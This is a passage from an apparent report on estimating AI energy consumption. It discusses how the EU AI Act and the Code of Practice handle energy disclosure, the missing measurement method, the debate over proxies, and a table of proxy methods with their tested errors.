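An assessor can use company-wide shares to estimate how much energy to add to each query for AI work other than inference. Fernandez and colleagues quote figures that inference takes 70% of the power Meta uses for AI and 60% of Google's, which would add 43% and 67% to the energy of each query. Epoch AI's estimate that training, experiments and inference each took about a third would add about 200%. The assessor should say whose share it is and how old it is.

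Others argue that life cycle assessment is unnecessary when one stage dominates. Counting only inference may be enough for the most heavily used models. But when few people use a model, as with many research models, training and experiments account for nearly all of its impact, and a per-query figure means little.

### What EU law accepts

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document each model's known or estimated energy consumption. If they don't know it, Annex XI lets them estimate it from the computing resources used. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

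The European Commission's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, includes a model documentation form. Developers use it to record the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, and the method behind the figure. For inference, they record only the FLOPs used on a benchmark task, along with the task and the hardware. FLOPs are a weak basis for an energy estimate because dividing them by peak efficiency gave a hundredth of the measured energy for one large language model. Developers give this information to the Commission's AI Office only on request, and the office keeps it confidential, so outside assessors won't see it.

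The form also has an exemption. A developer that can't estimate its training energy because a cloud or hardware company hasn't supplied crucial information may state what is missing instead. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudsman in October 2025 that the exemption violates the Act and makes its transparency duties unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the Code as a whole. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in February 2026 and closed it on 8 October with an outcome that does not bind the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*).

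#### The missing measurement method

The Commission can adopt a binding method for calculating these figures but appears not to have done so by early December 2026. In November 2024, one of its officials said at an event that it would put a method into a delegated act, a type of EU regulation, once it had one. A colleague recalled that AI's energy use had been "hardly possible to measure" during the negotiations on the Act (Euronews, 2024).

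In April and May 2026, the Commission consulted developers and others on how to measure energy use in training and inference. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission will use the answers for a study, a measurement framework and possibly an energy label for AI. According to MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system*, the Act gives the Commission no legal basis for such a label.

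*AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024) argues for measuring energy at the server level, which would include the processors, memory and fans that chip sensors miss. It also argues for interpreting the EU AI Act to cover inference as well as training.

#### Should the law accept proxies?

Developers who rent their machines often have no energy readings, so they would find it hard to meet a strict requirement to measure. Pachot and Petit defend proxies more broadly, arguing that refusing to approximate doesn't make the debate more rigorous because it leaves room for claims that nobody can check.

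The main objection is that "computing resources" can refer to very different measures. Estimates from GPU-hours and the measured power of similar servers came within about 11% of actual training energy on average. For GPT-3, dividing an operation count by peak efficiency gave less than a fifth of the true figure. Both methods use computing resources, so without a prescribed method, two honest developers could report figures that differ fivefold for the same run. In its own consultation, the Commission said that a full picture needs data on electricity and hardware as well as computing resources.

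The exemption in the form is harder to defend than the fallback in the Act. A developer that rents chips normally knows their type and the hours it paid for, which is enough for a reasonable estimate. It may not know the data centre's PUE, but it can assume a value and state the assumption.

The Green Software Foundation criticises the Act because it requires developers to document energy use but not to measure carbon emissions, and because it ignores embodied emissions. Reporting emissions would require developers to disclose where they trained the model, which is the largest source of uncertainty for Scout.

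In September 2026, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports filed a complaint that EU rules keep the energy and water use of individual data centres secret (Stanciuc, 2026, *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*). Publishing those figures would give assessors a measured total to compare with their estimates, at least for sites that do mostly AI work.

### Which proxy to use

The errors in the table come from the tests described in this section and earlier ones. Most tests covered only a few types of chip, so the errors may be larger on other chips.

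| Question | Proxy to use | Tested error | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two similar models uses more energy per run? | FLOPs | Correlation of 0.87 with energy for 1,200 image classifiers; no significant relation on one of two tasks for very small models | FLOP counts less than 50% apart, or different batch sizes or number formats |
| Which of two models with different designs uses more? | FLOPs, if they differ by well over threefold | Threefold difference in energy at equal FLOPs | One model leaves the chip far below its rated power |
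| How much energy did a training run use? | GPU-hours × measured power of similar servers | About 11% on average for a formula fitted to such servers | Chips waited for data for much of the run |
| The same, if only the operation count is known | FLOPs ÷ (peak efficiency × utilisation) | 1.6 to 5.6 times too low for five language models without the utilisation term | Known GPU-hours imply a very different utilisation |
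| How much did a job on one's own machine use? | CodeCarbon | 20–30% too low on one workstation | The job ran on the main processor or lasted only seconds |
| What would a job use on another chip? | Measured speed and power on both chips | Not tested; differs twofold from scaling by peak speed | The benchmark used another batch size or number format |
| Which hosted model uses more per answer? | Output tokens | 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order | The models differ greatly in size |
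| How much does a chatbot query use? | Speed and power of a busy server running a similar open model | Roughly a factor of two for open models; not tested for closed ones | Long reasoning, agents or a service with few users |
| How much does an organisation's AI use take? | Logged model calls × mean energy for each kind of call | Median × visible prompts missed 70–93% in a simulation | The mix of reasoning and agent calls is unknown |
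| How much will the sector use in a few years? | Chips in use × power × load factor | Low-graded studies, which extrapolated from proxies such as traffic, gave 480–2,000 TWh for 2023, against a best estimate of 300–380 | The forecast looks more than five years ahead |
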